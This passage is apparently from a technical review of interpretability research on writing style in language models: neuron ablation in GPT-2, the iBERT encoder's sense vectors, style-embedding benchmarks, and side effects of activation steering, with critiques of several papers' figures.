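Switching off neurons and using the new decoding method together raised style accuracy and lowered perplexity in all 12 kinds of rewriting, compared with the unedited model. When the task was to make toxic sentences neutral, the decoding method alone lowered accuracy slightly, from 47.7% to 46.8%. Switching off neurons alone raised it to 52.6%, and doing both raised it to 55.4%.

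The rewrites sometimes lost content. A score for similarity of meaning fell in 9 of the 12 cases, mostly by a small amount. Part of that drop is harmless, because the unedited model scored well by copying its input. But one of the paper's examples shows a more serious change. Given the impolite sentence "It's hot, open the window," the unedited model only added "please", while the edited model wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?" The edited version is more polite, but the speaker now opens the window instead of the listener, and it doesn't mention the heat.

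### The Melville experiment

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons that distinguish Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* from an imitation by GPT-4, using about 14,000 words of each. The search covered all 32,768 neurons in the last 8 of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters.

Of these, 27,122 responded differently to the two texts at the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05). Chance alone would produce about 1,600. Some of the strongest fired on short words such as "said" and "took", which Melville uses often, and others fired at clause boundaries.

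If these neurons produce Melville's style, switching them off should make the model's prose less like Melville's. Enkhbayar had the model continue three prompts from the story and scored the results on a mixture of short words, sentence length and commas. The score for the unedited model was 0.793. Switching off neurons in layer 21 changed it as follows:

| Neurons switched off | Change in style score |
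|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | almost none |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

With 50 neurons turned off, the score reached 0.997. Enkhbayar offers three explanations. The neurons may "correct" the model's prose towards a formal, cautious manner. They may suppress particular choices, such as very short words. Or they may detect literary features so that the model can avoid them, in which case the neurons selected by the statistics were the wrong ones for the purpose.

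There are also more mundane explanations. The model chose its words partly at random and wrote only 250 tokens per prompt, so the scores could easily vary from run to run. The results were erratic: switching off neurons in one, two, three or four layers at once lowered the score by 3.4%, 11.4%, 1.8% and 20.7% respectively. Enkhbayar reports no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which would have shown whether switching off *any* 50 neurons raises the score.

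The choice of neurons is another problem. Enkhbayar ranked them by how much their responses differed between the two texts, regardless of which text produced the stronger response. Some of the 50 may have responded more to GPT-4's imitation, and removing those should bring the prose closer to Melville. The size of the differences is also unclear, because the paper gives the largest effect as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. The significance tests overstate the evidence because the passages they compare are not independent. There are 156 passages of 512 tokens from a story of roughly 19,000 tokens, so each word must appear in about four of them.

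A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean better or more Melvillean prose. The story was probably in GPT-2's training data. Given one of the opening lines, the unedited model produced "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men", which is Melville's own phrase. An edit that scores higher than this text on commas and short words could easily make the prose less like Melville's.

Finally, Enkhbayar tried amplifying the neurons that responded more strongly to Melville's writing, and this too shifted the text towards his style. Multiplying the top 20 in each layer by 2.5 raised the share of short words from 38% to 46% and the average sentence length from 18 words to 22. If those neurons mainly suppressed literary style, amplifying them should have shifted the text away from it, so the experiment gives little reason to think that they do. It does show that a neuron's response to a text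 does not reliably predict the effect of removing that neuron.

### Detecting a style and producing it

A neuron can read one feature from the residual stream and write a different one back. A neuron that responds to semicolons, for example, may make another semicolon more likely, make it less likely, or have no effect on punctuation.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes "suppression neurons" near the end of models with the same architecture as the one Enkhbayar used. Each neuron lowers the probability of a group of related words, such as years, yet it fires far more often when the next word belongs to that group. The researchers think these neurons fire when such a word is plausible but not certain, and that they help keep the model's prediction from becoming too confident.

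A neuron that suppresses semicolons would be very active while the model read Melville, so researchers comparing activations would label it literary. Switching it off would make the model write more semicolons. Enkhbayar's third explanation requires this mechanism, but nobody has checked whether the neurons in that experiment work this way.

Other models contain similar neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to a particular token and then remove information about it from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons detect with what they write to the stream in 12 newer models. Many neurons in the early and middle layers strengthen the direction they detect, while more of those in the last few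 layers weaken it. One late neuron makes the model less likely to write "again", and often fires strongly where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". In GPT-2, neurons that weaken their own input are mostly in earlier layers, so a finding about its neurons may not carry over to newer models.

A model may still recognise a style after the neurons that respond to it are switched off. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond selectively to humour, sarcasm, metaphor or hyperbole. Setting the humour neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy at recognising humour by 10.7 points. Accuracy also rose for metaphor and hyperbole, by 3.4 and 4.5 points, but fell by 4.2 points for sarcasm. Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons take over when some are missing.

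They also devised a gentler method that weakens neurons instead of silencing them, and this reduced accuracy in every category. They present the drop as proof that the neurons matter. But the procedure selects more neurons and weakens them more strongly if accuracy has not fallen on a separate set of examples, so a drop on the final test is not very surprising.

In other cases, the components that detect a property also help produce it. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons in a model, 1.1% of its total, that respond to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Switching them off changed the category of the next word 41.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in the same layers. The Melville experiment lacked this kind of comparison. The comparison would be stricter if the random neurons were normally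 as active as the grammatical ones, because switching off a neuron that rarely fires does little.

Directions also vary in how much they affect a model's behaviour. Srivastav found that a direction separating English from Chinese also controls which language a model writes. Adding it in one layer of a small Qwen model made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. By contrast, *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a signal in Google's Gemma that researchers could read from the activations but could not use to reliably steer the model's choices about risk. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that best matched a classifier for true and false statements were not the ones that most affected the model's behaviour.

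In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show how to tell detectors from producers before editing a model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break an activation into a few active features out of thousands. For each feature, they found the words that its direction should promote. An input score measures how often the feature fires on those words, and an output score measures how much more likely the model is to write them when the feature is turned up. Few features scored high on both.

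One feature responded to the word "primary" but was useless for steering. Turning it up high made the model just repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero for words about hair, but turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Computing the output score takes only one run of the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,". When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, their result on a steering benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. (The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to lower scores from an earlier study.) The output score suits features with a recognisable vocabulary, such as one for hair. It would be harder to apply to irony, because an ironic sentence can use the same words as a sincere one.

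## What did removing single components of the iBERT encoder show?

Researchers have to search an ordinary language model for the neurons or directions they want to edit, because it isn't designed with a separate part for each style. The iBERT encoder avoids that search because its output is a sum of eight separate parts. When Anand and colleagues removed a part, the styles they had matched with it usually weakened. They also concluded that two of the parts, one matched with pronouns and verbs and the other with determiners and certainty, hold some meaning. This may be true, but their measurements give it little support.

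### Sense vectors

The design comes from a generating model. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each token in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors", which are the same in every sentence. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the text and decides how much each vector counts. The representation of the token at position i is

o(i) = Σ w(s, i, j) c(s, j)

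where the sum runs over every sense s and every position j that the model can see. Here c(s, j) is sense vector s of the token at position j, and w(s, i, j) is its weight, which is never negative. Only the weights depend on context.

The vectors do not correspond to dictionary senses. One vector for "science" makes "fiction" and "denial" more likely as next words, while another promotes "experiments" and "rats".

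Sense 10, which affected pronouns, also encoded stereotypes about who does which job. For many professions, it raised the probability of the stereotypical pronoun, such as "she" after "nurse". Hewitt and colleagues measured this bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so 1 means no bias. Setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, so more than half of the bias above 1 came from elsewhere. Removing the fraction of sense 10 that worked best for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, projecting a gender direction out of the profession word lowered it only from 7.02 to 6.72.

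Hewitt and colleagues think that no architecture is inherently interpretable, including their own. But their design guarantees that a given sense vector pushes the model's predictions in the same direction, however much weight it gets.

Anand and colleagues adapted the design to an encoder, iBERT, with eight sense vectors per token, each with 768 numbers. A token has the same vectors in every sentence, so the vectors for "she" cannot encode whom "she" refers to in a particular sentence. If iBERT represents that at all, it must do so through the weights.

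The encoder pools its token representations into one vector for the whole sentence. The researchers tried four versions, which differ in how evenly they blend the eight senses. A setting called τ controls this, from 0 (strongest sense only) to infinity (all senses equal). Two versions use these extremes and two use values in between. The researchers ran the removal experiments on the version with τ = 10. They call this blend "peaked" in one place and say it leans towards uniform in another, and the second description fits their scale better.

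iBERT started from the weights of ModernBERT, an existing encoder, and was trained to fill in missing words in web text. For comparison, an ordinary BERT encoder was trained from the same starting weights. Training continued until each model stopped improving. For the versions that read up to 128 tokens, this took iBERT 142 passes through the data and BERT 36, and iBERT was still slightly worse at predicting the missing words.

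### Learning style from triplets

iBERT learned about style through contrastive training, which uses triplets of texts. Each triplet has an anchor, a positive text in the same style and a negative text in a different style. The encoder learns to place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative. One common formula for the error is

error = max(0, d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + m)

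where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.1 and squared distances of 0.3 to the positive and 0.2 to the negative, the error is 0.2. It reaches zero once the negative's squared distance is larger by at least 0.1.

Anand and colleagues took one set of triplets from Patel and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features. The two sentences in a pair paraphrase each other, but one has the feature and the other has less of it or none. In one triplet for active voice, the anchor is an active sentence about a designer handbag, the positive is an active sentence about rising temperatures and tropical disease, and the negative describes the handbag in the passive. In half of the roughly 320,000 triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, so the encoder has to ignore shared content to get the right answer.

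A second set came from Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*. They used authorship as a stand-in for style and built 210,000 training triplets from Reddit comments. In each triplet, the anchor and the positive have the same author, and the negative is by someone else in the same conversation as the anchor. This limits differences in topic but does not remove content altogether. As Wegmann and colleagues point out, someone who writes "my husband" is probably not the person who writes "my wife" in the same conversation.

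### STEL and Style-or-Content

*Does It Capture STEL?* (Wegmann and Nguyen, 2021) introduced a test of whether an encoder represents style. The test gives the encoder two anchor sentences with the same content but different styles, such as "gonna be late, sorry" and "I apologise, but I shall be late". The encoder must match each anchor to the sentence in the same style from a second pair, such as "that movie was so good" and "The film was most enjoyable". The second pair is about an unrelated topic, so knowing the topic does not help.

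Style-or-Content, which Wegmann and colleagues introduced a year later, tests whether an encoder matches sentences by style even when another option shares their content. Given only "gonna be late, sorry", the encoder has to pick "that movie was so good", which matches its style, over "I apologise, but I shall be late", which matches its content. Guessing gives 50%, but an encoder that follows content can score close to zero. RoBERTa, a standard encoder with no style training, scored 80% on STEL and 5% on Style-or-Content. The best encoder in the 2022 study scored 71% and 42%.

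Some test items have doubtful answers because the test guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is more formal than the other. If the anchor is only slightly informal, a polite paraphrase may be closer to it in style than a sentence full of slang.

Anand and colleagues' versions of both tests keep the original names but cover 45 style contrasts, the 40 from GPT-4 and five from the earlier natural texts. In their STEL, the encoder must pick the right style label from a list instead of matching two pairs, so a score of 38% is far better than guessing. The table also includes a test of whether two documents have the same author, on which guessing scores 50. All results are for inputs of up to 128 tokens, and the first three columns show results after training only on GPT-4's sentences.

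| Encoder | STEL | Style-or-Content | Same author | Style-or-Content after training on author triplets alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 31.6 | 91.5 | 60.6 | 27.5 |
| iBERT, even blend | 37.5 | 92.3 | 60.9 | 8.0 |
| iBERT, strongest sense only | 28.5 | 88.7 | 59.0 | 6.7 |
| iBERT, τ = 1 | 38.3 | 92.8 | 58.2 | 7.4 |
| iBERT, τ = 10 | 38.1 | 92.5 | 58.3 | 7.3 |

Three of the four iBERT versions beat BERT on STEL by about six or seven points, and the results varied little across five training runs. These versions were only about one point ahead on Style-or-Content and had no clear advantage at recognising authors. Most of the contrasts in these tests come from the same GPT-4 dataset as the training triplets, so the scores are weaker evidence of how the models handle natural writing.

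The low scores in the last column are harder to explain. Anand and colleagues describe their Style-or-Content test as sorting texts into the two sides of each style. An encoder that hadn't learned the styles should get about half of those answers right, not 8%. Scores that low make sense in the original test, where an encoder that follows content nearly always chooses the paraphrase. When Patel and colleagues ran that test on their GPT-4 sentences, the encoder that the 2022 team had trained on author triplets scored 25%, close to BERT's 27.5% in the table.

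If the researchers used something like the original test, iBERT relied on content even more than BERT did after training on author triplets. They suggest instead that BERT scored higher because it used topic as a substitute for style, but relying on topic would have lowered its score on that test.

### Matching styles with senses

To find out what each sense does, Anand and colleagues gave it a "probing" score for each of the 40 GPT-4 contrasts. A higher score means a closer connection between the sense and the contrast. They then used an optimisation procedure to sort 21 of the contrasts into groups, and labelled each group.

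| Sense | Styles in its group | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emojis, conjunctions, personal pronouns | Surface-level markers |
| 1 | All capitals, emoticons, long words, numbers in place of letters | Orthographic and visual style |
| 2 | Humour, sarcasm, metaphor, offensive language | Affect and expressive tone |
| 3 | All lower case, misspellings | Textual correctness and noise |
| 4 | Function words, nouns made from verbs | Functional grammar |
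| 5 | Active voice, contractions | Syntactic voice and register |
| 6 | Pronouns, common verbs | Pronoun and verbal focus |
| 7 | Determiners such as "the", certainty | Grammatical commitment |

The scores divide the senses less clearly than the groups do. For emojis, all eight senses scored between 0.92 and 0.94. For certainty, sense 7 scored 0.69, sense 6 scored 0.68 and the lowest score was 0.61. Sense 6 scored highest for pronouns in general, sense 0 for "I" against "you", and sense 7 for "I" against the third person singular.

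Four of the 21 styles, including both of those listed for sense 3, scored higher for a sense other than the one in the table. All lower case, for example, scored 0.84 for sense 3 and 0.98 for sense 7.

### Removing one sense at a time

Anand and colleagues set one sense to zero and measure how far the sentences in a style move relative to the averages for other groups of sentences. They use cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. The change is

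change = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

A positive result means that the sentences moved closer to the average, and a negative result means that they moved away.

For metaphorical sentences, the target effect is the change in their distance from the average for literal sentences. The non-target shift is the percentage change in the same metaphorical sentences' distance from the average for another style, such as sentences without emojis, averaged over all the other styles. A clean edit should have a large target effect and a non-target shift near zero.

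These formulas first appeared in the March 2026 conference version. The results table was already in the October 2025 version, and its caption suggests a different non-target measurement, in which sentences with emojis move relative to sentences without them. That would show whether removing a sense for metaphor keeps sentences with and without emojis apart, which the distance between metaphorical and emoji-free sentences does not show.

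The next table gives the published results. The "recomputed" columns, which are not in the paper, show the results of applying the formula for change to the paper's average distances.

| Sense | Target distance, before → after | Target effect, published | Target effect, recomputed | Non-target distance, before → after | Non-target shift, published | Non-target shift, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
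| 0 | 0.812 → 0.459 | 38.5% | 43% | 0.405 → 0.278 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.725 → 0.321 | 58.0% | 56% | 0.390 → 0.250 | 15.2% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.563 → 0.310 | 40.4% | 45% | 0.412 → 0.299 | −2.2% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.333 → 0.469 | 65.7% | 65% | 0.414 → 0.324 | −4.3% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.336 → 0.168 | 46.3% | 50% | 0.392 → 0.232 | 7.7% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.326 → 0.237 | 26.1% | 27% | 0.452 → 0.271 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.531 → 0.395 | 25.5% | 26% | 0.403 → 0.272 | −10.7% | 33% |
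| 7 | 0.353 → 0.328 | 7.0% | 7% | 0.488 → 0.347 | −2.6% | 29% |

The target effects are mostly large. Removing sense 3 moved lower-case and misspelled sentences about two-thirds of the way towards normal ones. Sense 7 is the exception, as removing it barely changed the distances for determiners and certainty. iBERT must encode most of its information about these styles elsewhere, so calling sense 7 the "certainty" sense would be misleading.

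Sense 7 seems to matter more for capital letters than for its own two styles. In one of the paper's plots, removing it brings lower-case sentences 70% closer to properly capitalised ones, ten times its average effect on those two styles. The caption describes this as an edit of "grammatical commitment".

### Do senses 6 and 7 carry meaning?

Anand and colleagues write that removing senses 6 and 7 "harms separation among non-aligned styles", citing the negative non-target shifts for both senses. They suggest that these senses hold meaning that several styles share. They think the senses plausibly reflect "broader discourse semantics", because pronouns, verbs, determiners and certainty all help to convey who did what and how sure the writer is.

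But a negative shift in their formula means the distance grew. Removing sense 6 moved sentences 10.7% further from the averages for other styles, so it increased separation. Removing sense 0, 1, 4 or 5 brought sentences closer to those averages. Sense 1, whose styles are capitals, emoticons, word length and numbers in place of letters, had the largest published shift, 15.2%.

Sense 7 is set apart by the styles listed next to it rather than by how the encoder behaved without it. If a growing distance is a sign of shared meaning, senses 2 and 3 should count as semantic too, because their shifts are also negative. Sense 3 has a larger negative shift than sense 7, but its styles are lower case and misspelling, and the researchers do not call it semantic. If only the size of the shift matters, sense 7 ranks sixth out of eight.

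The recomputed figures are within about five points of the published ones for the target styles, but they differ by 21 to 43 points for the other styles, and four of those eight figures change sign. Judging by the average distances, removing any sense brought sentences 22 to 41% closer to the averages for other styles. For senses 5, 6 and 7, the distance to those averages fell more than the distance for the target styles.

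Both sets of figures could be correct, because an average of percentages can differ from the percentage change in an average. Suppose there are only two other styles:

| | Distance before | Distance after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Style B | 0.10 | 0.20 | −100% |
| Average distance | 0.45 | 0.30 | 33% |

The average of the two percentages is −25%, but the average distance fell by 33%. The published formula averages percentages, so a style that starts very close can dominate the result. Averaging the distances first gives more weight to styles that start far away.

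The paper's table gives only averages, so it cannot show whether a few nearby styles caused the difference or whether one of the columns contains a mistake. Reporting the distance for each style would settle this. Until then, the claim that most edits left other styles almost unchanged is also in doubt. If the recomputed figures describe iBERT better, senses 6 and 7 are not unusual, because their shifts of 33% and 29% are well within the range for the other six.

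Removing a sense can also change a sentence's distance to other styles even when the sense has no meaning in common with them. Suppose one sense adds (2, 0) to a sentence's vector and another adds (0, 1), giving (2, 1). The cosine distance from this vector to a style average at (0, 1) is 0.55. Removing the first sense leaves (0, 1), so the distance falls to zero, although the second sense has not changed. The same removal raises the distance to an average at (1, 0) from 0.11 to 1. Removing part of a sum usually changes its direction, and cosine distance depends only on direction. The researchers could have accounted for this by comparing their results with those from removing random components of the same size, but they report no such test.

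There are also too few senses for each style to have its own. The training data has 40 contrasts, so each sense has to cover five on average, and some cover many more. Sense 6 had the highest probing score for 11 contrasts, including contractions, misspellings, punctuation and sentence complexity, but the experiment counted only pronouns and common verbs as the targets for this sense. Removing it should therefore affect several "non-target" styles even if it contains no meaning. Pronouns may also be more common in informal sentences, which would link them to still more styles.

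The paper's plots do not resolve these problems. They use t-SNE, a method that reduces vectors of hundreds of numbers to two dimensions. It is designed to keep close neighbours together but can badly distort longer distances, and Anand and colleagues say that readers should interpret the plots only qualitatively. Two of the plots show that sentences in all capitals stay apart from normal ones after sense 0 or sense 2 is removed. This is some evidence that the edits are local, but it covers only one style and two senses, neither of which is 6 or 7.

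Most importantly, nobody checked whether the edited vectors had lost any meaning. The experiment measured distances between groups of sentences that differ in style, so any claim about meaning is an inference from changes in those distances. The sentences were also very short, with a median of 10 tokens in the test set, which left little room for discourse semantics.

### Content in other style vectors

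There is better evidence that encoders trained on style keep some content. The encoder that Patel and colleagues released in October 2024, StyleDistance, was an attempt to reduce it. On tests with natural sentences, it averaged 87% on STEL but only 29% on Style-or-Content. It recognised style well when content could not interfere, but when the two competed it chose the paraphrase about 71% of the time. That was still an improvement on the 2022 encoder, which scored 22% on the same tests. (The 42% mentioned earlier comes from a set made up mostly of formality and sentence complexity, whereas this average gives five styles equal weight.)

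Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, looked for content more directly. They wrote simple positive and negative sentences about food or drink, with sentiment independent of topic, and trained classifiers to predict both from style vectors. The classifiers identified the sentiment every time. They identified the topic 97% of the time from StyleDistance vectors and 96% from the 2022 encoder's vectors, where guessing would give 50%.

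The topic was therefore easy to read from vectors that should have held only style. But the sentences were very simple, and a classifier can use even a faint trace of topic, so the 97% result does not show that topic strongly affects the distances between vectors. The Style-or-Content scores are better evidence of that. Wibisono and Wang did not test iBERT, but Anand and colleagues trained it on triplets from the same two sources.

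*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) comes to a more reassuring conclusion. Its researchers trained a decoder to turn a style vector back into the prompt that had asked for the style. They read a random sample of the decoded prompts and found no sign of the original texts' content. But a decoder that has learned to describe style might leave out the topic even if the vector contains it, so a classifier trained to find the topic is a stricter test.

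This evidence makes it plausible that some part of iBERT holds content as well as style. It doesn't show that the content is in senses 6 and 7, or that it is discourse semantics, such as how sure the writer is, rather than the sentence's topic, such as drinks.

### Testing the claim directly

A direct test would keep the style fixed and change the meaning. For pronouns, researchers could use pairs such as "Anna called Maria because she needed help" and "Anna called Maria because she could help". Both sentences contain one "she", which most naturally refers to Anna in the first and Maria in the second. Researchers could train a classifier to predict the referent from iBERT's vectors, using different verbs and names for training and testing so that it could not memorise the answers. If sense 6 carries this kind of meaning, removing it should reduce the classifier's accuracy more than removing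 another sense or a random component of the same size. The classifier would first have to work on the unedited vectors, and it might not, because iBERT was trained to ignore content.

"There is no doubt that the drug works" and "There is some doubt that the drug works" have the same length, sentence structure and number of determiners, but they differ in certainty, or how strongly the writer commits to the claim. Removing sense 7 should make them harder to tell apart if it encodes certainty, and have less effect if it mainly responds to how often words like "the" appear. iBERT's training triplets treat certainty as a style, but whether it is style or meaning is a separate question.

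*Style or Content?* (2026) measures how much content a style classifier retains, using passages that exist in two styles. It trains simple linear maps to bring the two versions of each passage together, then counts how often a passage's nearest neighbour in the other style is the same passage. Running this more general test of content on iBERT before and after removing each sense would show which senses help to identify a passage by its content. The test would mostly detect topic, so it could not replace the tests with "she" and "doubt".

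## How much else changes when a model's style is steered?

Steering a text-generating model towards one trait usually changes many others, and so does asking for a style in a prompt. Anand and colleagues had to infer iBERT's side effects from distances between vectors, but a generating model's side effects are visible in its text, and researchers in 2026 scored such text on dozens of traits at once. Their results are less informative about whether the model's claims change, partly because the usual measures are poor at detecting this.

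### What the usual instruments miss

Researchers mostly rely on style classifiers, similarity scores, perplexity and model judges, all of which can miss changes in what a sentence claims. For example, an edit might change "The drug may reduce how often people get migraines" to "The drug reduces how often people get migraines", which makes the claim stronger. Another edit might keep "may" but replace "people" with "you", which changes whom the claim is about.

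A style classifier estimates how strongly a text shows one style. The three sentences are about equally informal, so a formality classifier would give them similar scores. Detecting the change in certainty would require a second classifier trained on certainty.

Similarity scores compare an edited text with the original. Some count shared words. Others use an encoder to turn both texts into vectors and calculate the cosine between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how AI systems come to store hearsay as fact, reports such scores for variations on "Alice is an admin".

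| Version | Similarity to "Alice is an admin" |
|---|---|
| Adds "might" | 0.92 |
| Adds "probably" | 0.91 |
| Paraphrase that is just as confident | 0.90 |
| Adds "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| Alice is a viewer instead | 0.86 |
| Alice is not an admin | 0.78 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

The sentences with "might" and "probably" scored slightly higher in similarity than the faithful paraphrase. Hedging barely affected the overall similarity, even though a linear classifier could tell hedged sentences from confident ones every time. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also reports that encoders generally fail to capture hedging. The researchers trained encoders on extra sentence triplets to make them more sensitive to it.

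Similarity scores can also penalise a good edit. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) points out that they cannot distinguish a change of style from an error in content, so they fall as the style changes more. For example, a formal original might read "Administration of the drug may reduce the frequency of migraine". The overstated version "Administration of the drug reduces the frequency of migraine" shares eight of its nine words with the original. The faithful informal version "The drug may reduce how often people get migraines" shares only four of nine, so a count of shared words would give the overstatement a higher score.

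*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also tests a method that turns each text into a graph of its meaning and compares the graphs. These graphs can mark a claim as only possible, so the comparison could detect a missing "may". But one missing node would hardly change the score of a long answer.

Perplexity helps detect broken grammar and repetition, but it can miss a dropped "may", because "reduces" is as fluent as "may reduce". Model judges are more flexible, because researchers can ask them any question. A judge asked about certainty could detect the missing "may", but one asked about overall quality might even reward the omission. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), model judges were biased against answers with phrases that expressed how sure the speaker was. People were almost unaffected. They judged correctness with 87.3% accuracy when the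 answers contained no such phrases, and 87.0% when the answers expressed doubt.

Changes in content are harder to measure when a chatbot answers open-ended questions, because there is no original text whose content the answer should keep. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random will also answer the same question differently each time, even without steering. The differences between one steered answer and one unsteered answer can therefore come from chance as well as from steering.

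### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, dealt with this variation by generating about 128,000 answers per model. They listed 67 behaviours and measured how steering towards one affects the rest. A few of the behaviours are styles in the ordinary sense, such as humour, punchy advertising copy and simplicity for beginners. Most concern what an assistant does, such as asking clarifying questions or adding tests to code. They tested Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B from Google and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba.

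They built what they call a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one:

1. For each behaviour, take about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and compute the difference of means at the last token.
2. Keep only the directions that reliably change their own behaviour. This left 52, 52 and 47 to steer in the three models, but all 67 behaviours stayed in the table as possible side effects.
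3. For each direction, find the widest range of strengths at which the text holds up, with perplexity no more than 20% above normal and little repetition.
4. Steer at one middle layer, using five evenly spaced strengths from that range. Generate four answers at each strength for each of 96 prompts.
5. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.
6. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength rises. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

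The last step gives

effect of behaviour i on behaviour j = width of i's range × average slope of j's scores

For example, suppose steering towards humour at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04 gives average empathy scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 5 and the range of strengths is 0.08 wide, so the effect is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points.

The steering strengths range from negative to positive, so an effect of 0.4 is the difference between steering away from humour and steering towards it. Going from no steering to steering towards humour changed empathy by only half as much.

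The prompts came from six sets because some behaviours appear only in response to certain kinds of prompt. They included ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code, questions about a document, messages from angry customers, creative writing tasks and requests that might be harmful.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
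| Side effects per steered behaviour | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Side effects were therefore common but mostly small, and their number varied with the behaviour being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

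Some of the largest effects are almost true by definition. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, but the judge's instructions define a minimal answer as one that volunteers nothing extra and initiative as volunteering extra suggestions. Ong and colleagues checked whether pairs of styles like this explain the results as a whole. Pairs that almost never occur together in ordinary text were about as common among the significant effects as among all pairs, and similarity between the written definitions explained only a few per cent of the matrix. Overlapping definitions therefore affect particular entries more than the overall finding.

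In another check, steering with a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007 points. This makes it unlikely that just any push to the activations would have produced the same side effects. But the control covered only six cells with one random seed. The real directions also point broadly the same way, and a random direction would not share what they have in common. A stricter control would use directions from prompts that differ in some trait outside the list.

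The scores also depend on the judge. A second model, from the Qwen family, ranked answers in nearly the same order as the judge (correlation 0.93). The evidence from human ratings is much weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The judge met the researchers' standard for agreement on only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies.

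### Saying more or saying less

One pattern, which Ong and colleagues call elaboration versus terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Answers at one end show more initiative, give more examples and explain more background, while those at the other end are punchy and minimal.

A single pattern in a matrix has a simple form:

effect of i on j ≈ push of i × response of j

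Each steered behaviour has one number for how far it pushes the model towards elaboration, and each measured behaviour has one number for how it responds to that push. Multiplying the two gives the change in the measured behaviour. If steering towards analogies has a push of 0.5, and initiative and punchiness have responses of 1 and −0.8, then initiative rises by 0.5 and punchiness falls by 0.4. Neither change requires a specific link between analogies and initiative or punchiness.

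The pattern still accounted for 71 to 76% of the variance after the researchers corrected for answer length. They made this correction because the judge might give long answers higher scores for everything, which could have created the pattern. They estimated how the judge's scores vary with length in unsteered answers and subtracted that effect from the steered scores. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so the list of behaviours alone does not produce the result.

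Much of the change under steering is therefore in how much the model says. A direction meant to make answers friendlier could add content, such as examples, background and suggested next steps, without making any existing claim stronger or weaker. But roughly half of the significant effects were due more to other patterns than to elaboration.

### Effects that run one way

Side effects are often asymmetric. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes caveats along with everything else, while an answer full of doubts covers less of the question. Nearly all the opposite-signed pairs kept their signs when the researchers measured each half of the prompts separately.

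This is a problem for the common shortcut of expecting side effects when two steering directions are similar. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, is the same in either order, so it has to predict that steering thoroughness affects uncertainty as much as steering uncertainty affects thoroughness. Plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three matrices. The best of several variants reached 23%, and which variant worked best depended on the model.

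Two directions can even be at right angles and still interfere. *Producing* a behaviour and *recognising* it may involve different vectors, as some of the neurons in earlier experiments suggest. Ong and colleagues built their forecasting method around this difference. It has three parts:

- v, the steering direction for the behaviour that the editor wants to change.
- r, a "probe" for each possible side effect. This is a vector trained to predict the judge's score from the activations at a later layer.
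- W, a matrix trained to predict the activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier.

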